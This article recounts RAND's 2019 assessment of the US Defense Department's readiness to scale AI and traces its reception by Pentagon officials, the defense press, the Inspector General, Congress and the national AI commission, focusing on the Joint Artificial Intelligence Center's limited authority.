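# How RAND's 2019 assessment of the Pentagon's readiness for AI was received, and what it changed

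## What did the RAND report find, and what did it recommend?

In December 2019 the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organization, published an assessment of how ready the US Department of Defense was to use artificial intelligence on a large scale. The work came from RAND's National Defense Research Institute, a federally funded research centre whose sponsors include the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Staff. In *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) judged the department "significantly challenged" on all six dimensions they examined, and made 11 recommendations. The most far-reaching concerned the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's focal point for AI since 2018, which had commissioned the study. The RAND team concluded that the department had given the JAIC a mission without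 the powers to carry it out.

### The JAIC and the law behind the study

According to GovAI's *JAIC*, an article from a research group on AI governance, the idea for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) dates to October 2016, when the Defense Innovation Board recommended a well-resourced central organization for applied AI research. The board is a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon's leaders. Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan signed the memo that created the JAIC on June 27, 2018. In a summary for government contractors, the law firm Covington (2018) listed the center's goals as delivering AI tools faster, spreading their effect across the department and coordinating the department's AI activities.

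The new centre, the JAIC, sat below the top tier of the Pentagon and reported to the department's Chief Information Officer, Dana Deasy. Its first director, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan (not the deputy secretary of the same surname), said in a March 2019 statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee that the deputy secretary had directed Deasy to establish it.

The memo, which Tarraf and colleagues reprinted, "highly encouraged" other parts of the department to collaborate with the JAIC on new AI initiatives, and told them to "coordinate" with it any initiative worth more than $15 million a year. The director was to keep an accounting of AI initiatives, but that passage gave him no right to refuse one. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) made these powers sound larger, describing oversight of almost all AI work in the military services (the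 Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps) and the defense agencies, with an exception for projects under $15 million.

At about the same time, Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2019, the annual law in which it sets defense policy. Section 238 told the Secretary of Defense to put a senior official in charge of coordinating the department's AI work. Under Section 238(e), that official had one year to complete a study of AI and report to the congressional defense committees. The study had to review the technology and the department's competitiveness in it, and give near-term advice on organization, talent and investment. It also had to recommend data standards and new legislation. Section 238 is still law, and in June 2026 Representative Harrigan proposed, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, putting the head of the JAIC's successor office in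 charge of the same coordination.

In Section 238(e), Congress ordered a study from a Pentagon official and did not mention RAND. Lt. Gen. Shanahan chose RAND NDRI in December 2018, when he asked it for an independent assessment "in the spirit of" the section. He was not yet the official the law described, but the department had designated him as that official by October 2019.

Congressional staff directly shaped the work. On January 11, 2019, members of the RAND team met the staffers who had drafted the language. The staffers wanted an inward look at whether the department was well placed to build and buy AI, rather than the comparison with China or Russia that the word "competitiveness" might suggest. They said they already had plenty of surveys of AI technology and would welcome some "myth busting" instead. The report therefore has little on whether the United States was ahead of its rivals,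 a question readers often bring to it. The JAIC, as sponsor, kept ethics out of scope because the Defense Innovation Board was drafting principles on it.

### How the RAND team worked

Tarraf and colleagues declined to define AI. They asked how well the department could build or acquire, test, field and sustain a broad set of AI technologies "at scale", meaning in general use rather than in pilots and demonstrations. They broke the question into six dimensions:

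- organization: strategy, structures, money and who has authority over what
- advancement: research, prototypes and testing
- adoption: buying, fielding and maintaining systems, and changing working methods to suit them
- innovation: the internal culture and the routes by which outside ideas come in
- data: the data themselves, the rules on their use, and storage and computing
- talent: recruiting, keeping and developing people

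Most of the evidence came from 102 interviews: 59 in the department, nine in other federal bodies, 25 in industry and nine in academia. The industry interviews included Microsoft, Lockheed Martin, investment banks and hospitals. The team chose the banks because they used AI in many ways, which it compared to the department's own range of uses. It thought the hospitals resembled the department in two ways. They had long used a mix of computer systems outsourced to several main contractors, and some had centres that brought AI researchers together with the medical staff who use AI. The government interviews took place from April 3 to August 29, 2019, according to the main text, though an appendix dates the first to February 27. The team also used six historical case studies, including the Pentagon's earlier ventures into AI, its handling of software and its adoption of drones. It separately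 reviewed the department's AI investments using raw budget data. RAND did not release the annex containing that review, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions about where the money was going.

Interviews like these are a sound way to learn what people inside a bureaucracy find obstructive, but they are weaker evidence of how common each obstacle was. They were loosely structured, the team took notes instead of recording, and a single researcher did the detailed sorting of the notes for each dimension. The team left out the intelligence agencies and the national laboratories, and acknowledged that access had partly determined whom it met, above all in industry. It also assumed that the department should scale AI throughout its work. Readers who would prefer a few well-chosen applications have less reason to accept the report's organizational advice.

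### Testing, data and talent

The team described AI as it stood in 2019, when the prominent advances were in image recognition, speech recognition and game playing. It divided military uses into three overlapping groups. Enterprise AI handles office functions such as personnel and finance, in controlled conditions where the department can recover from a mistake. Operational AI works in combat, where an enemy interferes, communications may be poor and failure can kill people. Mission-support AI, such as Project Maven, which helps analysts review drone video, falls between the two. In a later summary of the study, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) expected, as a rule of thumb, that investment from 2019 onwards would yield large-scale enterprise AI within five years, most mission-support AI in five to ten years, and most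 operational AI in more than ten.

Tarraf and colleagues used search to show why commercial progress in AI would not automatically carry over to military use. A commercial search tool favours precision, the share of its results that are relevant. An analyst looking for missile launchers in satellite images cares more about recall, the share of the launchers present that the software finds, and will accept false alarms to increase it.

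The bleakest technical finding was that the state of the art in verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E), the work of showing that a system performs as intended, was "nowhere close" to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications, particularly in safety-critical systems. Mathematical proofs of correct behaviour did not scale to large systems, and simulations could miss the part of the real world that mattered. Machine learning made the work harder because engineers had to vouch for the training data as well as the model. Some companies relied on watching a system in use and switching it off when it misbehaved. That works only if someone notices in time, the damage is tolerable and the operator can do without the system, and a military operator may not be able to count on any of these. The problem came up in 16 of the government interviews, and people in industry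 and academia reported it too, which makes this one of the better-supported findings. In S-2, one of its four strategic recommendations, RAND asked the department to advance the science and practice of VVT&E with industry and academia, and asked the JAIC to lead the coordination. In T-5, one of its seven tactical recommendations, it called for a VVT&E budget in every AI project.

The department's data were also in poor shape. Officials described waiting most of a year for access to data, then spending up to six months working out what the data meant. The team gave the example of an Army database that lists the number of tanks at a base without making clear whether it counts working tanks, tanks assigned to a unit or every tank on the site. Systems seldom exchanged data easily, and when contractors were involved, it was often unclear who owned the data. In recommendation S-3, the team urged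 the department to treat data as a critical resource and to share more of them while protecting sensitive data. In T-7, it proposed that the chief data officer open some data sets to outside AI researchers.

The department had no occupational category for AI workers and so no clear way to track or develop them. Interviewees in industry expected AI workers to change roles or employers every two to four years, which fits poorly with a military career. Recommendation S-4 therefore called for "permeability", or easier movement between uniformed, reserve, civilian and outside jobs. It also called for more openness, because the team thought the defense mission could not attract people who were not allowed to talk about it. The last recommendation on working practice, T-6, addressed the limited contact between the people who build AI and the people who use it. Because AI systems need repeated retraining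 and adjustment, the team wanted operators involved from early research onwards.

### A mission without the powers to match

The department's AI strategy, whose public summary appeared in February 2019, set out to transform every function of the department and made the JAIC the focal point for that work. Tarraf and colleagues found that the strategy had no baselines or metrics, so the department could not tell whether the transformation was happening. The services' AI plans lacked them too. The report made four tactical recommendations. The JAIC should write a five-year road map with measurable goals, starting with enterprise AI (T-1), and each service's central AI body should do the same (T-2). The JAIC should also lead a regular review of AI investments across the department (T-3) and hold a regular technical workshop on its AI programmes (T-4).

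The JAIC's larger weakness was its lack of authority over other parts of the department, which better planning would not have fixed. It had neither directive authority, the power to order them to start, change or stop programmes, nor budget authority, the power to direct their spending. Acquisition authority lets an office sign and manage its own contracts but gives it no control over anyone else's spending.

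Suppose the Army had spent $40 million a year on an AI system that locked its data into one contractor's format, while the department's strategy called for shared data and reusable tools. The Army would have had to coordinate with the JAIC because the programme was that large. The JAIC could then have recorded the programme, pointed out the conflict, offered its own common tools and asked Deasy to take the matter higher, but it could not have ordered the Army to change the format, stop the work or move the money elsewhere. If the programme had cost $10 million, the Army would not have had to coordinate. The Army might also have left a larger programme off the list of AI initiatives in good faith, because the department had not settled what counted as one, and its budgets did not separate out AI that formed a small part of a bigger weapon or vehicle.

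The evidence for this finding is strong. Several people in the department told the team that the JAIC could not direct investments or stop programmes, and the wording of the founding memo is consistent with this. There was also confusion about the JAIC's purpose. Some interviewees pictured it as a library of good practice, and others as a powerful agency reporting directly to the Secretary or the deputy secretary. The team could not establish whether the JAIC could submit its own multi-year budget requests.

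### The two options for reform

In Recommendation S-1, the team advised the department to match authority and resources to the mission of scaling AI, and offered two ways to do it.

Option 1 would strengthen the JAIC by giving it authority over the services' AI budgets and workforce. In the Army example, the JAIC could make the service change course or redirect the funds. The team thought this would probably need support from Congress, and acknowledged that Congress had recently moved in the opposite direction. In a reform that took effect in February 2018, Congress had deliberately weakened the power of the Secretary's senior staff over the services and returned much of the authority over procurement to the services. Option 1 would have meant asking lawmakers to make an exception for AI soon after that reform.

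Under Option 2, the services would keep that control. The JAIC's director would chair a council with one AI leader from each service, and each service would create or strengthen a central body to coordinate and invest in AI. In the Army case, the director would raise the conflict in the council and rely on the Army's AI body to resolve it. The department could do all this under existing law, but it would have been a real change for the services. For instance, one of the two leaders of the Air Force's AI team was a captain, which the RAND team took as a sign that the service was not making a serious effort to centralize.

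If that failed, the director would need the deputy secretary, who could give the Army an order. Both options therefore included a hearing, at least once a year, before the Deputy's Management Action Group. There, the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take up major questions of resources and policy, with the services' civilian and military heads invited. Under Option 1, the hearing would add visibility to powers the JAIC already held. Option 2 would rely on the hearing far more, and its success would depend on a busy deputy secretary choosing to overrule a service.

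Tarraf and colleagues did not formally choose between the two, and allowed that other arrangements might work. Their case for centralizing rests largely on companies that had adopted AI successfully, where orders and money came from the top and a core team led the change. One interviewee credited early centralization with a company's success. But a chief executive can usually move a division's budget, and the researchers conceded that the Pentagon may be more like a conglomerate of independent businesses than a single firm. Their history of Assault Breaker, a programme of the 1970s and 1980s for striking Soviet armour, gives some support to centralizing. The programme needed the Army and the Air Force to cooperate, and it languished without a clear owner. But immature technology and unrealistic expectations also held it back, and a stronger central office would not have fixed the technology.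 The researchers did not see central control as permanent, and expected the JAIC's role to change over ten years or more, and perhaps to end once AI had become ordinary throughout the department.

RAND also described a fallback if neither option proved practical, in which the JAIC could concentrate on setting policy and standards and developing centres of excellence and best practice. RAND thought this might bring meaningful but slower progress, and doubted it would be enough to spread AI quickly across the department.

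## How did Pentagon leaders and the defense press respond?

RAND published the study on December 17, 2019. In a statement to the press, Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to whom the JAIC reported, called it "a thorough and thoughtful critique of the state of AI within DoD" but neither accepted nor rejected any of its 11 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, he said the department would consider the study along with recent reports by the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body created by Congress. Because Deasy grouped RAND's advice with two other sets, later changes are hard to trace to any one of them.

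The JAIC's spokesman, Lt. Cmdr. Arlo Abrahamson, was more defensive. He told MeriTalk that the department "has not been standing still" since commissioning the study, and that it and Congress had already reached some of the same conclusions. He cited enacted and proposed legislation, as well as internal changes he called incremental. The dates of some of the department's changes partly support his account, though officials have an obvious reason to respond this way to a critical report.

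Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who had commissioned the study, seems not to have named it publicly. FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report* quoted a prediction he had made in September that 2020 would be a "breakout year" for putting AI into use.

### What the press took from the study

The defense press treated the study as bad news, but outlets differed on what the problem was. C4ISRNET, a military technology publication, reported that the study found the Pentagon had no coherent strategy for using AI, and Defense Daily ran the headline *Pentagon Lacking ‘Coherent Strategy’ For AI Development, Report Says*. Both went further than the study. Tarraf and colleagues called the strategy far-reaching and the vision behind it ambitious, but objected to its lack of metrics and the JAIC's lack of power. Inside Defense kept closer to the text by leading with the missing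 goals and metrics.

FedScoop stressed resources and the difficulty of scaling. Danielle Tarraf, the lead author, had encouraged that reading by saying that the JAIC "doesn't have the authorities or resources it needs". In the study itself, her team worried about how many years ahead the department would commit money, which FedScoop also reported, but said it had no basis for judging whether the JAIC's budget was big enough. The JAIC's funding was growing quickly, from an initial $93 million to a request of $268 million for fiscal 2020, but a large increase in a single year would not have resolved RAND's concern about longer-term commitments.

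Tadjdeh made a smaller mistake in *Defense Department's AI Posture 'Challenged'*, reporting significant problems in five of the six dimensions and leaving out innovation. The RAND team had judged the department to be challenged in all six, but left innovation out of the summary's list of the most critical points. Tadjdeh probably relied on that summary.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Efforts Disorganized* focused on scattered programmes and a weak JAIC. It was the most sceptical of these articles and gave the fullest account of the two options for reform. However, it wrongly presented $15 million, or 0.002 percent of the defense budget, as the only figure in the public report for AI-specific activity.

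In the main text of the study, that figure is only the threshold for coordinating a single project with the JAIC, not a measure of the total. The JAIC's own budget request was almost 18 times as large, and Tarraf and colleagues also mentioned a $2 billion, multiyear AI campaign at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The article was right on its broader point that nobody had a reliable total.

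### Did it matter that the JAIC paid for the study?

Breaking Defense also cautioned that the JAIC's director had hired the researchers who recommended a stronger JAIC, and it called the recommendation unsurprising. It respected RAND's scholarship but added that RAND was "not known for challenging the fundamental premises" of the questions the department asks.

RAND's formal assurances do not settle whether the study was independent. The congressional staffers had asked for an independent assessment, the team accepted sole responsibility for its objectivity, and Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, was an outside reviewer. These safeguards are useful, but most sponsored studies have similar ones.

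The report's content is better evidence. Tarraf and colleagues wrote that confusion about the JAIC "might not be entirely on the part of the audience". They considered its mission too vague to support a five-year plan and warned that, without a clearer objective, its showcase projects, called National Mission Initiatives, could end up unconnected. The first of these projects covered disaster relief and predictive maintenance, which forecasts when equipment will fail. The team admitted that starting with office functions was a less exciting goal than AI for combat. Much of this would have disappointed a sponsor looking for praise, although the team mostly blamed the department's leaders, who had not decided what they wanted the JAIC to be.

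Option 2 is also evidence against the suspicion, since it would have given the JAIC no new legal powers, though its council and hearings would have raised the director's standing. None of RAND's proposals would have closed the JAIC or moved its work elsewhere in the near term.

The remark about premises is the more serious criticism. The team stated that its analysis of the JAIC assumed, among other things, that the JAIC met a need for a central, well-resourced organization, that it would stay in that role for several years, and that it had to be able to do everything its founding memo and the AI strategy assigned to it. These assumptions lead almost automatically to the conclusion that the JAIC needed more power. Someone who doubted them might have preferred to give it a smaller job, which RAND considered only as a fallback.

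Shanahan did not invent these assumptions, however. The department's leaders set the mission, and the Defense Innovation Board had called for a central organization before the JAIC existed. The finding that the JAIC could not direct other offices' money also fits the wording of its founding memo. The sponsorship is therefore more reason to be cautious about the study's recommendations than about its findings.

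### The appointment in October 2019

On October 2, 2019, Deputy Secretary of Defense David Norquist designated the JAIC's director as the senior official for coordinating AI, a role Congress had told the department to fill by August 13. Tarraf and colleagues mentioned the designation in one sentence of their introduction, but they based their assessment of the JAIC's powers on government interviews that had ended in August. Breaking Defense mistakenly thought the designation had come too late for the study to include.

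The weakness RAND had found remained after the appointment. The JAIC could give the services "guidance", as Breaking Defense put it, but could not direct them. The director would have had clearer standing to object in a dispute with the Army, but no new power to act on the objection.

JAIC officials nevertheless thought the title mattered. They later told auditors that without it they had lacked the authority to coordinate AI across the department, and that this had delayed their work on common rules. Norquist also gave the director until March 30, 2020, to produce a formal AI policy, a division of responsibilities and a governance structure, working with the technical director for AI in the Pentagon's research and engineering office.

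### The Inspector General's audit

The DoD Inspector General was already checking the department's progress on that work. Its auditors conducted the *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) from April 2019 to March 2020. They had planned to look for gaps in how the department governed and protected its AI, but found no department-wide framework to examine, so they measured its progress towards one instead.

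The auditors interviewed officials across the department and asked its agencies and services to check an older list of 456 AI projects. Some had ended, and the corrected list had 446. The auditors inspected security at six projects, one in each of the four services and two run by contractors. All six had weaknesses that RAND's interviews were not designed to find, such as poor passwords, unmonitored user activity or inadequate physical protection. The six were not a statistical sample, so they cannot show how common such faults were in the other 440.

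On governance, the auditors acknowledged that the JAIC had hired staff, started projects and worked on ethical principles, which the department adopted in February 2020. They concluded that it had done little towards a common framework and would miss the March deadline for one. They recommended six elements:

- a standard definition of AI
- a guide to classifying AI information for security
- a reliable inventory of projects
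- a central store of shared data and tools
- legal and privacy standards
- a strategy for collaboration on similar projects

According to the DoD Inspector General, RAND had also identified four of the six. The auditors had studied the RAND report while drawing up their list, so the overlap is not independent confirmation. But they had their own evidence on some points, including the out-of-date project list, and they expressly endorsed RAND's proposals for regular reviews of AI investments and a workshop for technical leaders.

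The RAND team had argued that a single definition of AI for the whole department would be neither feasible nor particularly helpful. The auditors disagreed because they thought the department could not count its AI projects without one. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, for example, a technical manager classed a missile project as AI, while the project's own manager said it was an autonomy project whose missiles flew in predefined formations.

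Deasy, replying for the JAIC, cited RAND's conclusion as a reason not to write a new definition. He said a steering group had already agreed to use the one in the department's AI strategy. The auditors answered that nobody had sent that decision to the rest of the department, and left the recommendation unresolved.

The two sides disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Tarraf and colleagues had also said that the department needed a consistent way to decide what counted as an AI activity, but they doubted that a general definition would provide one. A senior Navy official suggested dividing the definition into types or tiers based on how the AI would be used, which might have satisfied both sides.

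Deasy's response on project tracking is a clearer sign that RAND's advice had reached the department's plans. He agreed that the JAIC would hold a "biannual AI portfolio review" with every part of the department, starting in mid-2020. The wording is close to RAND's "annual or biannual" review, which the DoD Inspector General had repeated and credited to RAND. But Deasy's promise to the Inspector General doesn't show that the reviews took place, and the department was already moving in this direction. In August 2019, his office had told the department's agencies and services to report AI investments in an annual budget document.

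The new committees are weaker evidence of influence. Deasy told the auditors that the JAIC's plan included an executive steering group, a working group and nine subcommittees. This looks something like the council in RAND's Option 2. But on November 7, 2019, nearly six weeks before RAND published, the JAIC had shown the auditors a draft memo creating the steering group. The JAIC sponsored the study, so it might have known what the team was thinking by then. In October, the Defense Innovation Board had also recommended a department-wide AI steering committee as part of its work on ethics.

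### The JAIC changes its role

During 2020 the JAIC also began putting more effort into helping the rest of the department build AI. Lt. Gen. Michael Groen of the Marine Corps, who succeeded Shanahan that year, called the early period, when the centre had tried to start AI adoption through its own projects, "JAIC 1.0". According to MilitarySpot's *Artificial Intelligence Enablers Seek Out Problems to Solve* (2020), he said these efforts had produced results but had not been transformational enough.

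The main tool for this was the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. In C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's artificial intelligence hub shifts its approach to now seek out problems* (2020), Groen said the platform would also offer testing practices, help with contracts, and training. For example, a commander receiving a new airman could look up which AI courses the airman had completed. The JAIC planned to offer the first services in 2021 and to assess whether organizations were ready to use AI.

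Some of this matches the advice of RAND's team, which had wanted shared infrastructure and worried about isolated projects. But the JAIC had begun work on the platform in 2019, under the department's own AI strategy, so the idea did not start with the study. Groen also seems to have moved away from RAND's priorities. FedScoop's *JAIC sees its data platform as key to driving AI innovation across DOD* (2020) described a greater focus on the warfighter, whereas Tarraf and colleagues had put office applications first.

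The new role also suited the JAIC, which could not give orders. The center could offer the Army a common platform and expert help, but the Army could turn them down. This role was close to RAND's fallback of spreading standards and good practice.

### A summary mistaken for a new assessment

On January 26, 2021, RAND published a short brief on the study. In it, Tarraf and colleagues said they were summarizing the earlier report, and they counted the years in their AI adoption forecasts from 2019. AI Trends' *RAND Corp. Finds DoD “Significantly Challenged” in AI Posture* (2021) nonetheless described the brief as a "recently-released updated evaluation".

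The brief repeated the 2019 verdict without assessing the effects of a year of audits, new committees and a change of role at the JAIC. Readers of that article could easily have concluded that RAND had looked again and found no improvement. The brief appeared a few weeks after Congress had used the NDAA for fiscal 2021 to change the JAIC's position.

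## Did the report shape what Congress and the national AI commission did?

In the NDAA for fiscal 2021, Congress moved the JAIC closer to the top of the Pentagon and allowed it to sign its own contracts, but did not let it direct the services' AI spending, the main element of RAND's Option 1. The JAIC's new place in the hierarchy is closer to what the national AI commission (NSCAI) recommended in March 2020 than to anything RAND proposed. The commission and the RAND team agreed on much else, especially testing, but there is no confirmed citation of the study in the commission's reports, and the agreement has other likely causes.

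### A shorter route to the deputy secretary

The JAIC provisions took shape in the House Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities. Its *H.R. 6395—FY21 National Defense Authorization Bill*, dated April 29, 2020, proposed that the JAIC's director report directly to the deputy secretary, who could leave administrative tasks to the Chief Information Officer. It also proposed making the deputy the official responsible for coordinating AI, a title Norquist had given the JAIC's director the previous October.

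Congress kept the new reporting line in the final bill. Lindsey Sheppard of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told C4ISRNET that this showed AI would remain a priority whatever the next administration did to other technology programmes.

It also mattered in disputes like the example of the Army system locked into one contractor's data format, because the JAIC's director could now appeal directly to the deputy secretary instead of going through Deasy. That appeal would have been necessary under Option 2 but not under Option 1.

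A second provision in the subcommittee's draft affected the services more directly. It called for the director to be able to find, use and share the armed forces' data and AI models, and for the deputy secretary to develop standard data formats for the department. RAND had also urged the department to share more data. With this access, the JAIC could have found the Army's format problem sooner, but it still could not have changed the contract.

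### Power to buy, but only for itself

Until then the JAIC had usually had its contracts awarded by the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, or the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the Pentagon buy commercial technology. In May 2020, shortly before he retired, Lt. Gen. Shanahan said the lack of acquisition authority was slowing the centre down. Sheppard told C4ISRNET that it could take years to set up a suitable contract, even when an office had found a good product.

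Congress dealt with this in Section 808, which is reprinted with the legislators' notes in Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*. It told the Secretary of Defense to give the JAIC's director the contracting powers of an agency head, with several limits:

- The director could commit no more than $75 million from each year's funds to new contracts, from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2025.
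- A new acquisition executive would supervise the buying and answer to the Pentagon's acquisition chief on acquisition matters.
- The JAIC would get at least ten staff for the work, all drawn from the department's existing personnel.
- The department had to send Congress a plan, then wait 30 days before using the authority. It also had to demonstrate a working product of it by March 15, 2022.
- The authority would end on October 1, 2025.

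Congress limited the JAIC to $75 million of new contracts a year through fiscal 2025, so the JAIC could in principle have signed $375 million of them over the five years. C4ISRNET described the limit as a maximum of $75 million "through fiscal year 2025", which could be read as a five-year total. Congress set this ceiling without adding any money. The annual limit was a little over a quarter of the $268 million the JAIC had requested for fiscal 2020.

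Under Section 808, the services kept control of their own money. The JAIC's acquisition executive could negotiate agreements with the services, represent the JAIC in talks with their civilian heads and seek a place for it in joint working groups. In the Army case, the JAIC could now buy a rival tool with an open data format and offer it to the Army, but the Army could decline and keep its existing contract.

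Only the House bill included this limited power. According to Wifcon, the Senate accepted the provision after changes to its details.

### A board without the services

The subcommittee had also proposed a board of directors for the JAIC. The official above the JAIC's director would chair it, joined by five under secretaries (the senior civilians in charge of areas such as policy and acquisition) and up to five outsiders. The final bill changed this to a board of advisers. According to C4ISRNET, the Secretary would appoint its members from industry and academia, and they would meet at least quarterly to advise on technical, ethical and workforce questions.

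Neither version reserved a seat for the Army, Navy, Air Force or Marine Corps, whereas RAND's Option 2 would have put the services' AI leaders on the council. An outside professor might have given the JAIC good advice on data formats, but could not have committed the Army to adopting a particular format.

When lawmakers rewrote the JAIC's legal position, they left the services' budgets alone. They may have considered Option 1 and rejected it, or never considered it at all. Leaving the budgets alone is consistent with the 2018 reform, which favoured the services. It was not a rejection of all of RAND's advice, because Option 2 needed no new law. RAND declined to choose between the two options, which makes its influence harder to test, because almost any step that strengthened the JAIC would have agreed with some part of the advice.

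### Where did Congress get its ideas?

The change to the JAIC's reporting line most likely came from the NSCAI. The commission's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) restated its March 2020 advice that the JAIC's director should report to the Secretary or the deputy secretary, and that the post should stay with a three-star officer who had extensive operational experience. The subcommittee's text made the same change to the reporting line within about two months of the March advice. Neither of RAND's options required the JAIC to report to someone new.

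Congress also had more reason to listen to the commission than to RAND. It had created the commission to give this kind of advice, and the commission issued recommendations every quarter, partly to inform budget and legislative decisions. The commission's July and October 2020 memos included draft legislation, though the July drafts covered other subjects, such as laboratory funding and recruitment.

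For acquisition authority, the nearest known prompt is Shanahan's own request in May.

The study could also have reached Congress. Tarraf and colleagues listed congressional audiences among their intended readers and had met the staffers who drafted Section 238, the section the subcommittee amended to change the JAIC. Someone on the committee staff probably knew the study, and staff could have used it without the bill showing that they had.

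The legislative record offers little evidence that the report influenced Congress. The subcommittee did not mention RAND in the draft's provisions on the JAIC or in the summary of them. It did credit outside work elsewhere in the same document, citing three National Academies reports on social science research and telling the department to act on a Government Accountability Office report about North Korean chemical and biological weapons. But it did not credit the NSCAI for the JAIC provisions either, so the omission is as much evidence against the NSCAI's influence as against RAND's. The House committee did not mention RAND in its one-sentence explanation of the acquisition provision, and neither did the final negotiators in their short note on how they had settled it.

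The Future of Defense Task Force (2020) is a better test of RAND's influence because its report has footnotes. Eight members of the House Armed Services Committee, led by Seth Moulton and Jim Banks, published it in September 2020, nine months after RAND's study. In their main passage on AI, they quoted the NSCAI's interim report at length and called it "highly robust". They also cited the Congressional Research Service and the department's AI strategy, but not the RAND study.

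The House Armed Services Committee's Future of Defense Task Force report cited a RAND commentary on Syria and recommended that Congress hire RAND or a similar body to study which older weapons and bases would still be useful over the next 50 years. Its main AI proposals concerned weapons programmes, such as requiring every major programme to evaluate at least one AI or autonomous alternative before receiving funds. The report noted continuing cultural resistance to AI in the department, a complaint similar to those of RAND's interviewees, but it did not ask for the JAIC to control anyone's budget.

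### Did the NSCAI cite the study?

The commission reached some of RAND's conclusions in its interim report of November 2019, a month before RAND published its assessment, so it could not have taken them from RAND's published text. According to the NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations*, the interim report treated the adoption of AI for defense as an urgent national imperative. The *Second Quarter Recommendations*, published in July 2020, listed more of the interim report's findings: government strategies recognized the importance of AI but stalled in the bureaucracy, the department's digital infrastructure was badly underdeveloped, and a shortage of resources was holding back its laboratories.

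RAND could have influenced the commission's later work, but the notes checked for this report do not appear to cite its study. None of the 61 footnotes in the July memo's chapter on research and testing cites it, nor do the first 64 endnotes to the memo's abridged guidelines for responsible AI. The NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a summary of the final report's chapter on testing, has six notes, none of which cites RAND. The notes to the passage on the JAIC in the NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) do not appear to cite the study either.

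The study could still be cited elsewhere. The final report of March 2021 runs to 756 pages, and its Blueprints for Action set out detailed steps for carrying out the recommendations. A citation there would show that the commission's staff had used the study. It would be much stronger evidence of influence if it supported a point about the JAIC's lack of authority than if it appeared in a list of background reading.

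The commission did acknowledge earlier work. In the July memo, it wanted the department to keep its software security approvals in one place, so that an office could reuse a check another office had already made, and it noted in a footnote that the Defense Innovation Board had recommended this in 2019. It also cited a 2016 study by the Defense Business Board, another panel of advisers, when it proposed using outside research centres to test commercial AI. RAND's absence from the same chapter is mild evidence that its study was not an important source.

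The July memo still has a good deal in common with RAND's advice outside testing:

| Subject | Tarraf and colleagues, December 2019 | NSCAI, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Five-year road maps with measurable goals, starting with office functions | A classified technology plan with measures of progress, starting from military problems |
| Office functions | Make these the first target for large-scale AI | List the tasks best suited to AI and encourage offices to buy commercial tools |
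| Data | Share more data and open some sets to outside researchers | Build a catalogue of the department's data for AI researchers |
| Talent | Make it easier to move between military, civilian and outside jobs | Create a reserve corps of technologists who work for the government part-time |
| Users | Involve operators from early research onwards | Put AI experts, specialists in the subject, buyers and users on the same team |

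RAND's report came out early enough to have influenced every row of the table, but these were common ideas. RAND and the commission were studying the same department and hearing from many of the same kinds of people. The commission said slow security approvals came up consistently in its discussions with researchers, developers and users. Its vice chairman, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defense. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, had led the Defense Innovation Board when it proposed a central AI organization in 2016, so part of the agreement between the two reports may come from that earlier proposal.

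### The shared call for new testing methods

RAND and the NSCAI come closest on testing. RAND had judged existing verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E) inadequate for AI. The NSCAI, which calls this work TEVV, concluded in its final report that "an entirely new type of TEVV will be needed".

The July memo explained that the department traditionally tested a system near the end of its development, but engineers keep changing an AI system after that point, and a system that works in one setting may fail in another. The commission therefore wanted testing to continue through development and use, with rules on when a new setting required a new test. It proposed a common framework for comparable tests, so that a buyer could choose between, say, two programs for spotting objects in overhead images. It also wanted shared tools, including simulated environments and mixtures of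 simulated and live testing.

The commission's practical advice differed from RAND's. The RAND team wanted the JAIC to coordinate the work, while the commission asked the Secretary of Defense to appoint a lead body, which it did not name, and to have the framework ready within six months. In its final report, the commission gave part of the job to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, which would supply standards and performance measures. The commission also seems to have trusted simulation more than the RAND team did. Both groups thought the underlying science needed more research.

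The commission also did not need RAND to learn that machine learning was hard to test. Its notes on system failures cite technical work dating back well before 2019, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. The commission had already named testing as a priority for federal research in March 2020. On this subject, the two reports seem to draw on the same body of expertise, which makes the finding more credible but is little evidence that RAND influenced the commission.

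### An accelerator instead of a commander

The commission's plan for the JAIC differed from Option 1. In its January 2021 draft, the NSCAI proposed making the centre the department's "AI Accelerator", a hub that would support development by many separate teams, and it kept the idea in its final report. According to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021), the commission also recommended an AI delivery team at each combatant command, the headquarters that run military operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. It reasoned that the commands' needs "routinely outpace centralized development".

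An accelerator could have offered the Army help but not given it orders. The commission made that kind of role its main plan, though RAND had treated it as a fallback.

RAND and the commission disagreed less about who should have the final word. The commission wanted strong direction to come from above the JAIC. In March 2020 it had proposed a steering committee on emerging technology, chaired jointly by the deputy secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The first two also preside over the Deputy's Management Action Group, where RAND wanted regular hearings on AI. The third reflects the commission's wider remit, since RAND had left the intelligence agencies out of its study.

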